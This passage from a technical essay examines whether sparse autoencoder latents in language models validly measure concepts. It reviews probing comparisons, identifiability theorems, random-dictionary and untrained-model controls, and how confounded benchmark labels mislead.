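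They took activations from Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods. To imitate a researcher who can use whichever method works best, they picked the method that scored best on validation data for each dataset and tested it on separate data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

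With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight datasets, they tested the probes on altered texts, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

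SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any amount of data or class balance. Flipped labels and altered texts make validation data misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those tests. Logistic regression did better on average. They repeated all the tests except the altered texts on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same result.

Any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents, with weights $w \cdot d_i$. If a probe on the latents does worse than one on the activations, then either the reconstruction error contains something useful, the probe uses too few latents, or it has fitted its training data badly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that on almost every dataset the AUC rose as they allowed more latents, up to 512, and in most cases it rose smoothly. If one or two latents carried the concept, we would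 expect a sudden jump. But some of these concepts are mixtures to begin with, such as whether a headline made the front page, so we shouldn't expect a single latent to represent them.

The results for individual latents are more informative about measurement. Automated interpretation described one latent as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. It measures an English expression, so its description is too broad. Another latent picked out each of three categories of news story with an AUC of about 0.99. A latent cannot measure three different topics, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was responding to text length.

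One latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences was more accurate than its AUC of 0.76 on a standard dataset of grammatical judgements suggested. Many of its apparent errors were errors in the dataset, which labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, they disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was more accurate than either a 128-latent probe or an ordinary probe, probably because both probes had learned from the faulty labels. This resembles, on a small scale, how intelligence tests came to correct the teachers' opinions that had first validated them. The SAE was not essential, though, since an ordinary probe also pointed to the mislabelled sentences.

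An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues traced much of this advantage to a weak baseline. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token and on 19.6% when they used all tokens. That second figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline probe also used all tokens, with learned weights.

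These comparisons test whether the sparse code makes decoding easier, not whether any latent measures a concept. A latent that measured deception perfectly would add nothing to an ordinary probe that was already perfect. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might help probes only a little, and they call their work one data point on the usefulness of SAEs. They also see an advantage in latents that a probe's accuracy doesn't reflect, which is that an SAE probe divides the task into parts researchers can inspect separately, while an ordinary probe gives one direction for the whole task.

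Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones, but their only baseline was probes on the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues think this choice of baseline matters but may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differ in models, data and ways of choosing latents.

In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed these objections. Their new SAE beats older ones on the 36 probing tasks of SAEBench, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports strong scores on such tasks even when core parts of the SAE stay random. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the new SAE was only marginally better than older ones. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues tested only the standard conditions, and they compared their SAE with a probe limited to a few coordinates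 of the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues had let the ordinary probe use all the coordinates, so their main objection still stands.

### What each type of SAE assumes

A latent can measure a concept only if the region of activation space where the latent is active can match the region where the concept occurs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Projecting Assumptions* where latents can be active in three common types of SAE.

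| Type of SAE | How a latent becomes active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its weighted sum is above zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
| JumpReLU | Its weighted sum is above a learned threshold | The same |
| TopK | Its weighted sum is among the $K$ largest | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |

Suppose a model encodes the weather along a single direction, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. A ReLU latent can be active for hot weather only, or for both mild and hot weather. It cannot be active for mild weather only, because no flat boundary separates mild from both cold and hot. A TopK SAE without offsets cannot single out mild weather either, because making an activation longer does not change which latents have the largest sums. A TopK SAE also uses the same number of latents for every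 activation, even though some concepts may need one direction and others several.

Hindupur and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE determines which concepts researchers can see at all is true of single latents but too strong for groups. If a ReLU SAE had one latent that started to respond at 1 and another at 2, then the first minus twice the second would be 0 for cold, 1 for mild and 0 for hot. A linear probe on the two latents could therefore measure mild weather, even though neither latent does so alone.

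Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both kinds of concept. This flexibility may make its reconstruction less accurate. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained a SpaDE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. It explained about 62% of the variance, while the standard SAE types explained at least 84%.

### Concepts that form curves

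Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. In Llama's activations, they found the circle of weekdays again, along with a helix for years and a bowl-shaped surface for colours. The usual picture of one direction per concept doesn't fit these shapes.

An SAE can reconstruct the days of the week perfectly without having a latent for any particular day. If the days are equally spaced clockwise around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the top, an SAE can rebuild all seven points with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, of which at most two are active at once. The "up" latent is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and 0 on the other days. The "right" latent is 0.78 on Tuesday, 0.97 on Wednesday, 0.43 on Thursday, and 0 on the other days. Together the latents identify every day exactly, but none of them represents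 Wednesday alone. Rotating all four directions by 20 degrees would change the latents' values but leave the reconstruction just as good.

Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve, as these four do. In shattering, different latents cover separate stretches of the curve, perhaps one for each day. Dilution lies between the two: many latents overlap, and no small group reconstructs the whole curve.

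The first experiment trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes had to share latents, and when more were active, several redundant latents responded to each point.

The Llama experiments used five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, keeping only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The activations came from prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as 199 years or 420 combinations of day and time. For each curve, a group of latents was built by adding, one at a time, whichever latent most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving until the group was much larger than the number of dimensions the curve occupies, an effect called dilution.

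Most SAEs had some latents that activated on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. An SAE would then represent 1987 by combining something like "ends in 7" with "the 1980s". Each latent might be a good measure of what it responds to, but measuring the year requires both.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many disappointing results with SAEs come from reading latents one at a time, and that an SAE with good reconstruction must have preserved the geometry. But an SAE that explains 85% of the variance overall could still lose a curve that accounts for 1% of it. They checked the curves they studied, but an SAE could still lose curves nobody has thought to look for.

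If the unit of measurement is a group of latents, researchers need a way to find the groups. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that activate together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one related to measurement error in scientific texts. They regard this grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things and blur the boundaries between groups.

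### When a sparse code is unique

Sparsity still constrains the code, which would be almost arbitrary without it. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the directions $d_i$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the directions $DM^{-1}$ with the code $Mz$ rebuild the same activation as $D$ with $z$. But $Mz$ usually has many more non-zero entries than $z$, so requiring a sparse code rules out nearly all of these alternatives.

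Suppose that no code has more than $k$ non-zero entries and that $D$ satisfies the spark condition, which requires any $2k$ of its columns to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If two such codes $z$ and $z'$ rebuild the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries, it must be zero by linear independence, so the two codes are the same.

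That argument takes the directions as given, whereas an SAE has to learn them. Suppose the data really are sums of $k$ directions that meet the spark condition, and there are enough examples. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the directions are then unique too, apart from their order and scale, so any method that reconstructs the data perfectly with codes this sparse must find them. Having $k+1$ random examples for every possible set of $k$ directions is enough. That makes 135 examples for 10 directions with 2 active at a time, but about $10^{122}$ for 16,384 directions with 40 active, which nobody could collect. This number is sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, gave guarantees that need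 far fewer combinations, tolerate noise, and can hold even if the researcher overestimates the number of directions.

Similar results exist for SAEs. According to *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error has unique features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the true features only when they are so sparse that almost every activation contains just one. Neither condition holds for SAEs in practice.

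Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, give conditions closer to practice. By "identifiable" they mean that separate training runs with unlimited data would produce nearly the same directions and codes. This requires four things:

1. The reconstruction error is low.
2. The data sample the space of activations densely.
3. Directions that occur together are distinct enough. For codes $v$ that use the latents active in any two observed activations, $(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2$ for some small $\delta$.
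4. Latents occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together.

The third condition also shows why the first matters. If two codes rebuild an activation to within a distance $\epsilon$, their reconstructions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, and the codes differ by at most $2\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. Suppose the activation has length 1, measured from the average, and $\delta$ is 0.2. At 99% explained variance, $\epsilon$ is typically about 0.1, so the codes can differ by at most 0.22. At 85%, the limit is 0.87, almost the length of the activation, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The codes of a real SAE may differ much less than this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

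Nelson and colleagues also find faults in the design of ordinary SAEs. Because latents cannot be negative, dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near-opposite, which violates the distinctness requirement if both are in use. The encoder is also too simple to find the best sparse code reliably, even when the dictionary is known. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. Agreement on the directions therefore doesn't establish that a latent's values are unique.

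Even when a code is unique, its features can be mislabelled. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together, where a method with a uniqueness guarantee will recover a mixture of the two. In the same way, if deception and secrecy always occurred together in the training text, an SAE could learn one stable latent for both. To find out which one the latent responds to, a researcher would need texts in which people keep secrets without deceiving anyone, or deceive others about something they have no wish to hide.

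## Tests against known features and random dictionaries

Because SAEs don't meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems in practice, researchers have turned to experiments. In one kind, they build artificial activations from known features and check whether an SAE finds them. In another, they replace part of the SAE or the model with random numbers and check whether the standard scores fall. If the scores don't fall, they are not evidence that the replaced part had learned anything.

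In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did both.

### Planted features

The test used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as planted features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. The SAEs trained on these activations had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which are the correct settings for this data, though nobody knows the correct settings for a real model. A planted feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular.

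When the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although they explained 67% of the variance. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in keeping the largest values across a batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. Since the TopK SAE succeeded, the data must have been sufficient to identify the directions, so the other two failed because of their design or training.

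Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text. The most common were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. TopK now recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth type, Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9% while explaining about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features these three recovered were very common. The most common 9% of features account for about 60% of feature activity in this set-up, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing nearly all the others.

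An SAE that has found a feature's direction may still measure the feature badly. Suppose all 3,200 directions were exactly right, and the SAE computed each latent as the dot product of the activation and that latent's direction. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.1. With 20 features active at strength 1, interference therefore changes each latent's value by about $\sqrt{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would get a value above 1 from interference alone. If the SAE kept the 20 largest values, only about seven would belong to active features.

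In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested the latents' values as well as their directions. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. They also made some features more likely to occur together. They gave their SAEs 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE has latents.

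For each latent, they found the planted feature with the closest direction and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations in which the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences in which the latent activates). Among the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Their first latents are trained to reconstruct activations without the others, which makes those latents more likely to cover general concepts. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.974.

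The F1 of 0.88 and the recovery rate of 9% are hard to compare because the two studies match latents to features in opposite directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with each latent and test how well it tracks its closest feature, while Korznikov and colleagues start with each feature and look for any latent that matches it. The first method is better for checking whether a particular latent tracks the concept it is named after, and the second for checking whether an SAE has a latent for a given concept, such as deception. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest average match and TopK the highest.

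SynthSAEBench also shows that reconstruction can improve while recovery gets worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations better than any other type of SAE but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance and matched the features even less well. The SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

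Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on artificial data is unlikely to work on a real model, because every feature in the artificial data really is a direction. This assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real activations in other ways. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

### Partly random dictionaries

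For a real model there are no known features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues looked at whether SAEs would score worse if they could learn less. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which are lists of 2,304 numbers, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. Besides ordinary SAEs, they trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction $d_i$ keeps its random starting value. The encoder learns as usual.
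- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again learns as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights $w_i$ that compute each latent's value stay random. Only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They compared the versions on explained variance, automated interpretation, sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they used the same method as Kantamneni and colleagues, but with one or five latents instead of 16 or 128, to predict properties such as a profession or a programming language.

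The causal editing test comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to isolate one attribute of an entity inside a language model. For Paris, these attributes include its country, France, and its language, French. The researcher runs the SAE on the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model then continues sentences about Paris using the edited activation. If the edit was meant to change only the country, the continuations should place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation).

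The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.50.

| Version | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

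The abstract of the February 2026 version says that the random baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, but the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline came that close on all three. The soft-frozen decoder did much worse than the full SAE when the probe used five latents, and the frozen decoder did much worse at editing.

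The frozen decoder's editing score is weaker than it looks. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, which averages to 0.5, and an edit that turns everything about Paris into Tokyo also averages 0.5. The full SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoder about 0.05 above it. In layer 19 of the same model and in a Llama model, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish any version from a useless edit.

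Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparisons across layers, models and SAE types, with three training runs for each. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference, but with only three runs each, this is weak evidence that the versions are equal.

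Some of the differences are also small compared with the noise in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. He estimated that two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by at least 0.035 in single-latent probing accuracy for the difference to be reliable. Averaging several runs lowers that threshold, but a gap of 0.03 is still close to the smallest difference the test can detect.

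### How much the frozen versions can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u.$$

Training can set $u$ freely, and $u$ contributes $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the squared length of $d$. If the true direction for a concept is perpendicular to $r$, the latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Cosine similarities between random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far higher than chance would produce.

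Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a particular true feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any latent's starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out a close match between the restricted latents and an arbitrary feature, but a latent that points partly towards a concept can still respond to it.

Their follow-up experiment is better evidence. They tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the highest cosine similarity with a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but single-latent probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend little on how far the decoder's directions can move.

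The encoder matters more for a measurement claim because it computes the latent's value. In both frozen-decoder versions, the encoder can learn when each latent should be active. Automated interpretation and sparse probing use only the latents' values, not the decoder. A latent with a random decoder direction may therefore score well because the SAE learned a detector. For the best version of the frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues also drew directions that varied in the same ways as real activations, which gave the decoder some information about the model before training. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, single-latent probing accuracy was 0.67 rather than 0.69.

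The frozen encoder is a stricter test of whether the latents' values depend on learning. It scored 0.64 on probing with one latent. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, measured by picking out activating passages, where guessing would give 0.5. On the same test, the full SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Learning the encoder helps, but many latents with random encoders still get a name that predicts their activity better than chance.

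### Matching a concept by chance

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary's size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. "By chance" has two possible meanings here, and only one fits the results.

First suppose the latents are noise, unrelated to the texts. A researcher has 1,000 examples, half of them deceptive, and picks the latent that classifies them best. Each latent's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. The best of 73,728 latents will be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, for an accuracy of 57%, or nearly 58% if the researcher also tunes its threshold. But that latent will be right 50% of the time on new examples. Sparse probing measures accuracy on new examples, so noise of this kind cannot explain a score of 0.64 or 0.69.

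Suppose the latents are random directions in activation space. Say the average activations of deceptive and honest texts are 10 standard deviations apart along one direction, and that activations otherwise vary equally in all directions. A probe along that direction would be almost perfect. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions will have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the probe direction. The two groups are 0.9 standard deviations apart along this random direction, so a threshold halfway between their averages classifies 67% of texts correctly. Accuracy would be the same on new texts, because the random direction carries some information about deception.

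The exact figures would differ for real activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others, but the example explains how a random direction can do about as well as the frozen dictionaries did. The direction leans slightly towards deception by chance, but its connection with deception is real. Probes succeed on random networks for the same reason, on a larger scale. Such a latent is still a bad measure of deception, because in the example only about 17% of the variation in its value comes from whether the text is deceptive. The rest comes from whatever else varies along that direction.

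### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies in which they had replaced the learned weights with random numbers of similar size. Some of these copies kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

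A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent was active. The scores for random and trained models were close in many settings, especially at the largest model size. At the smallest sizes, trained models scored more clearly above random ones.

Heap and colleagues also ran a trained model in which they replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared. The interpretability scores fell almost to chance. In the untrained and randomised models, by contrast, a token always starts with the same vector, and that consistency seems to be enough to produce latents that a language model can describe.

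Structure in a layer's input can survive random processing. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse code $z$, so an SAE might recover $z$ from the layer's output. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small artificial examples that random non-linear networks also preserve sparse structure and may even add to it. They did not determine whether preserved or added structure matters more in random transformers.

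The latents did differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In random models, latents at every layer tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. Standard interpretability scores don't capture this difference because they measure only how well a description predicts a latent's activity. A latent that responds only to the word "nature" can score as well as one that responds to an abstract property.

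Someone on a forum compared the result to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon, and others responded in a thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Several accepted the experiment but blamed the scoring method. One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, and that all three latents sampled from random models in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Another bet that features from SAEs on random models would turn out to be much worse on close inspection.

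The thread also quotes an earlier check that Anthropic published in 2023. Researchers there trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many latents that responded to single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Other latents responded to seemingly arbitrary selections of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

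Heap and colleagues largely agree with these replies. They write that their result does not imply that SAEs trained on real models fail to find meaningful features. They also write that high average scores are not sufficient evidence of learned computation.

A latent that responds only to "nature" in a random model is a good measure of that word, so the random model doesn't refute the measurement claim for that latent. But the model hasn't learned to represent the word or the concept of nature, because it hasn't learned anything. A researcher who claims that a trained model has learned either one needs evidence that could not also be found in a random model.

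*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a possible source of such evidence. Its SAEs also scored high on interpretability on a random version of GPT-2, but separate training runs on that model did not find the same latents.

### What a failed control refutes

If a random dictionary scores as well as a trained one, the test has failed to distinguish them, but the trained latents may still measure the concepts they are named after. Similarly, if a stopped clock and a working clock both show the correct time at noon, we can't tell which one works by checking them only then, but that is no reason to think the working clock is broken.

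How much a passed test should change our minds depends on how often latents without the property would pass it:

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } M \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid M)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } M)},$$

where $M$ means that the latent measures the concept it is named after. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a latent measures deception. If 95% of latents that measure their concepts pass a test and 90% of the others do too, passing raises our estimate only to 51%. If just 5% of the others pass, it rises to 95%. The controls are useful because they help estimate how often a latent would pass without measuring its concept.

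This affects one of Korznikov and colleagues' conclusions. TopK SAEs recovered planted features much better than the other types, but on real activations their frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the TopK SAE's success was an artefact of the artificial data. That may be true, but the real-model scores can't establish it. If those scores don't distinguish good features from random ones, they can't show that TopK stopped finding good features. The paper's general conclusion is more careful, presenting the work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

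A score that fails a control can still be useful for some purposes. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on planted features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they recovered those features. When the SAE was wide enough to cover at least some of the features involved, sparse probing ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. But with 16 latents and a single planted feature to detect, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, even though their average matches with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing may therefore help identify the better of two SAEs without showing that either is good.

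Chanin also tested the benchmarks with a perfect SAE built from the planted features. On Spurious Correlation Removal, which uses latents to remove a bias that researchers have deliberately given to a classifier, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. A researcher using this benchmark to choose an SAE could easily reject the better one. Chanin could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe and no language model to edit.

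Some tests do separate learned features from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained dictionaries also beat frozen decoders at controlling a model's answers on a grammatical task when researchers can edit only a few latents.

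*SAE-Audit* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It compares SAE latents with random directions and neurons on clinical trial protocols. A language model writes passages to match each feature's name, and the feature passes if it responds strongly to them. This test alone did not separate SAE latents from the alternatives. Random directions passed because they respond strongly to many passages, whether or not the passages match their names. When the passages were written for another feature's name, random directions and neurons still responded strongly to 36% to 66% of them, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE latents.

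This second comparison is a simple test of discriminant validity, like checking that an anxiety questionnaire does not also measure ambition. A latent that rarely activates would also pass, so the test is useful only together with the first. The second comparison is also too easy when the other features have names as unrelated to "deception" as "dosage" or "blood pressure", which is the same problem the comparison with random web pages had.

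## How concept labels in benchmarks can mislead

A random control can show that a latent's score depends on training, but not that the score is related to deception. Showing that requires someone to judge which texts are deceptive. Most benchmarks take these judgments from the labels in an existing dataset, and a latent that matches the labels gets a high score.

### How sparse probing uses labels

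The usual test is SAEBench's version of sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The labels give the profession of the person in a short biography, the product category or sentiment of an Amazon review, the language of a European Parliament text, the programming language of a GitHub file, or the topic of a news story. For each task, they average each latent's value over the tokens in each of 4,000 labelled texts and pick the latent whose average differs most between texts with the label and texts without it. They then train a logistic regression on that latent alone and report its accuracy on 1,000 other texts. They repeat this with two and five latents but give most weight to the single-latent result.

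Ranking latents by the difference between their mean activations on positive and negative texts can miss the best latent. A latent that averages 12 on positive texts and 10 on negative ones ranks above a latent that is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one, although the second separates the two groups perfectly.

The test is also noisy. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and a different variant scored best on single-latent probing in each of the three rounds. A newer version of the test, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, is much less noisy, though its scores still depend on the quality of the labels. When two SAEs are evaluated once each, a difference of 0.004 in single-latent accuracy is now enough to be reliable, compared with 0.035 before.

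The concept labels in a benchmark are measurements too. A star rating is a convenient proxy for the sentiment of a review, but a customer who loved a book may still give it one star because it arrived late. In Bridgman's terms, a column of labels is an operational definition, and somebody has to check that it measures the intended concept, as with the psychiatrists' ratings of rigidity.

Researchers often don't check whether their examples capture the concept they mean to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. These benchmarks test a model's abilities rather than what a latent tracks, but building them also requires choosing examples to represent a concept. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. One in eight benchmarks took all its items from datasets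 that were easy to get. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

### When something else comes with the label

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, half deceptive and half honest. Of the 500 deceptive texts, 450 are role-play, perhaps because having people act out a con was the easiest way to collect lies. Only 50 of the honest texts are role-play. A latent that responds only to role-play will be active on 450 deceptive texts and inactive on 450 honest ones, so as a deception classifier it is 90% accurate. If each group instead has 250 role-play texts, the same latent classifies 250 texts in each group correctly, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

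Suppose the dictionary also has a latent that tracks deception but misclassifies 15% of texts, whatever their format. It would score 85% on either collection. On the original one, sparse probing would probably select the role-play latent instead and give its 90% as the score for deception. Held-out texts from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they have the same mix. Neither would a random control, since the role-play latent may be an excellent, fully trained detector of role-play. The evidence against the role-play latent is that it misclassifies all 100 texts that contain role-play or deception but not both.

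In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who try to measure social concepts in text often measure what they call nuisance attributes instead, such as format, topic, length and authorship. Designers of SAE benchmarks know about this danger. Karvonen and colleagues cut the first 150 characters from each GitHub file in what they call a crude attempt to avoid licence notices, which might reveal the programming language. But nobody had anticipated the problem with the latent from Kantamneni and colleagues, which seemed to detect three different news topics and apparently responded to text length instead.

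In an extreme case, the label and the nuisance attribute divide a dataset's texts into exactly the same groups. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, deliberately set up such a case because it is common practice in research on reasoning. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 750 problems and trained probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning. They labelled the problems by source, not individually. The "deductive" problems all came from one set of logic questions, the "inductive" ones from a set of science questions, and the "abductive" ones, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, from a third set. At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the source dataset necessarily matched this accuracy because the two sets of labels were identical.

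Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

That conclusion is too strong. Removing what the dataset predicts removes the average difference between the three groups, which is nearly all a linear probe can use. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work. Their experiment does show that 100% accuracy on data like these is no evidence that the probe detects reasoning, because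 a probe that detects the source would do equally well. They also found that the model's written reasoning matched a description of the intended kind 42.5% of the time, which suggests that the model reasons in much the same way on all three groups. This supporting evidence is weaker because the descriptions were handwritten and the matching was crude.

### Latents named "reasoning"

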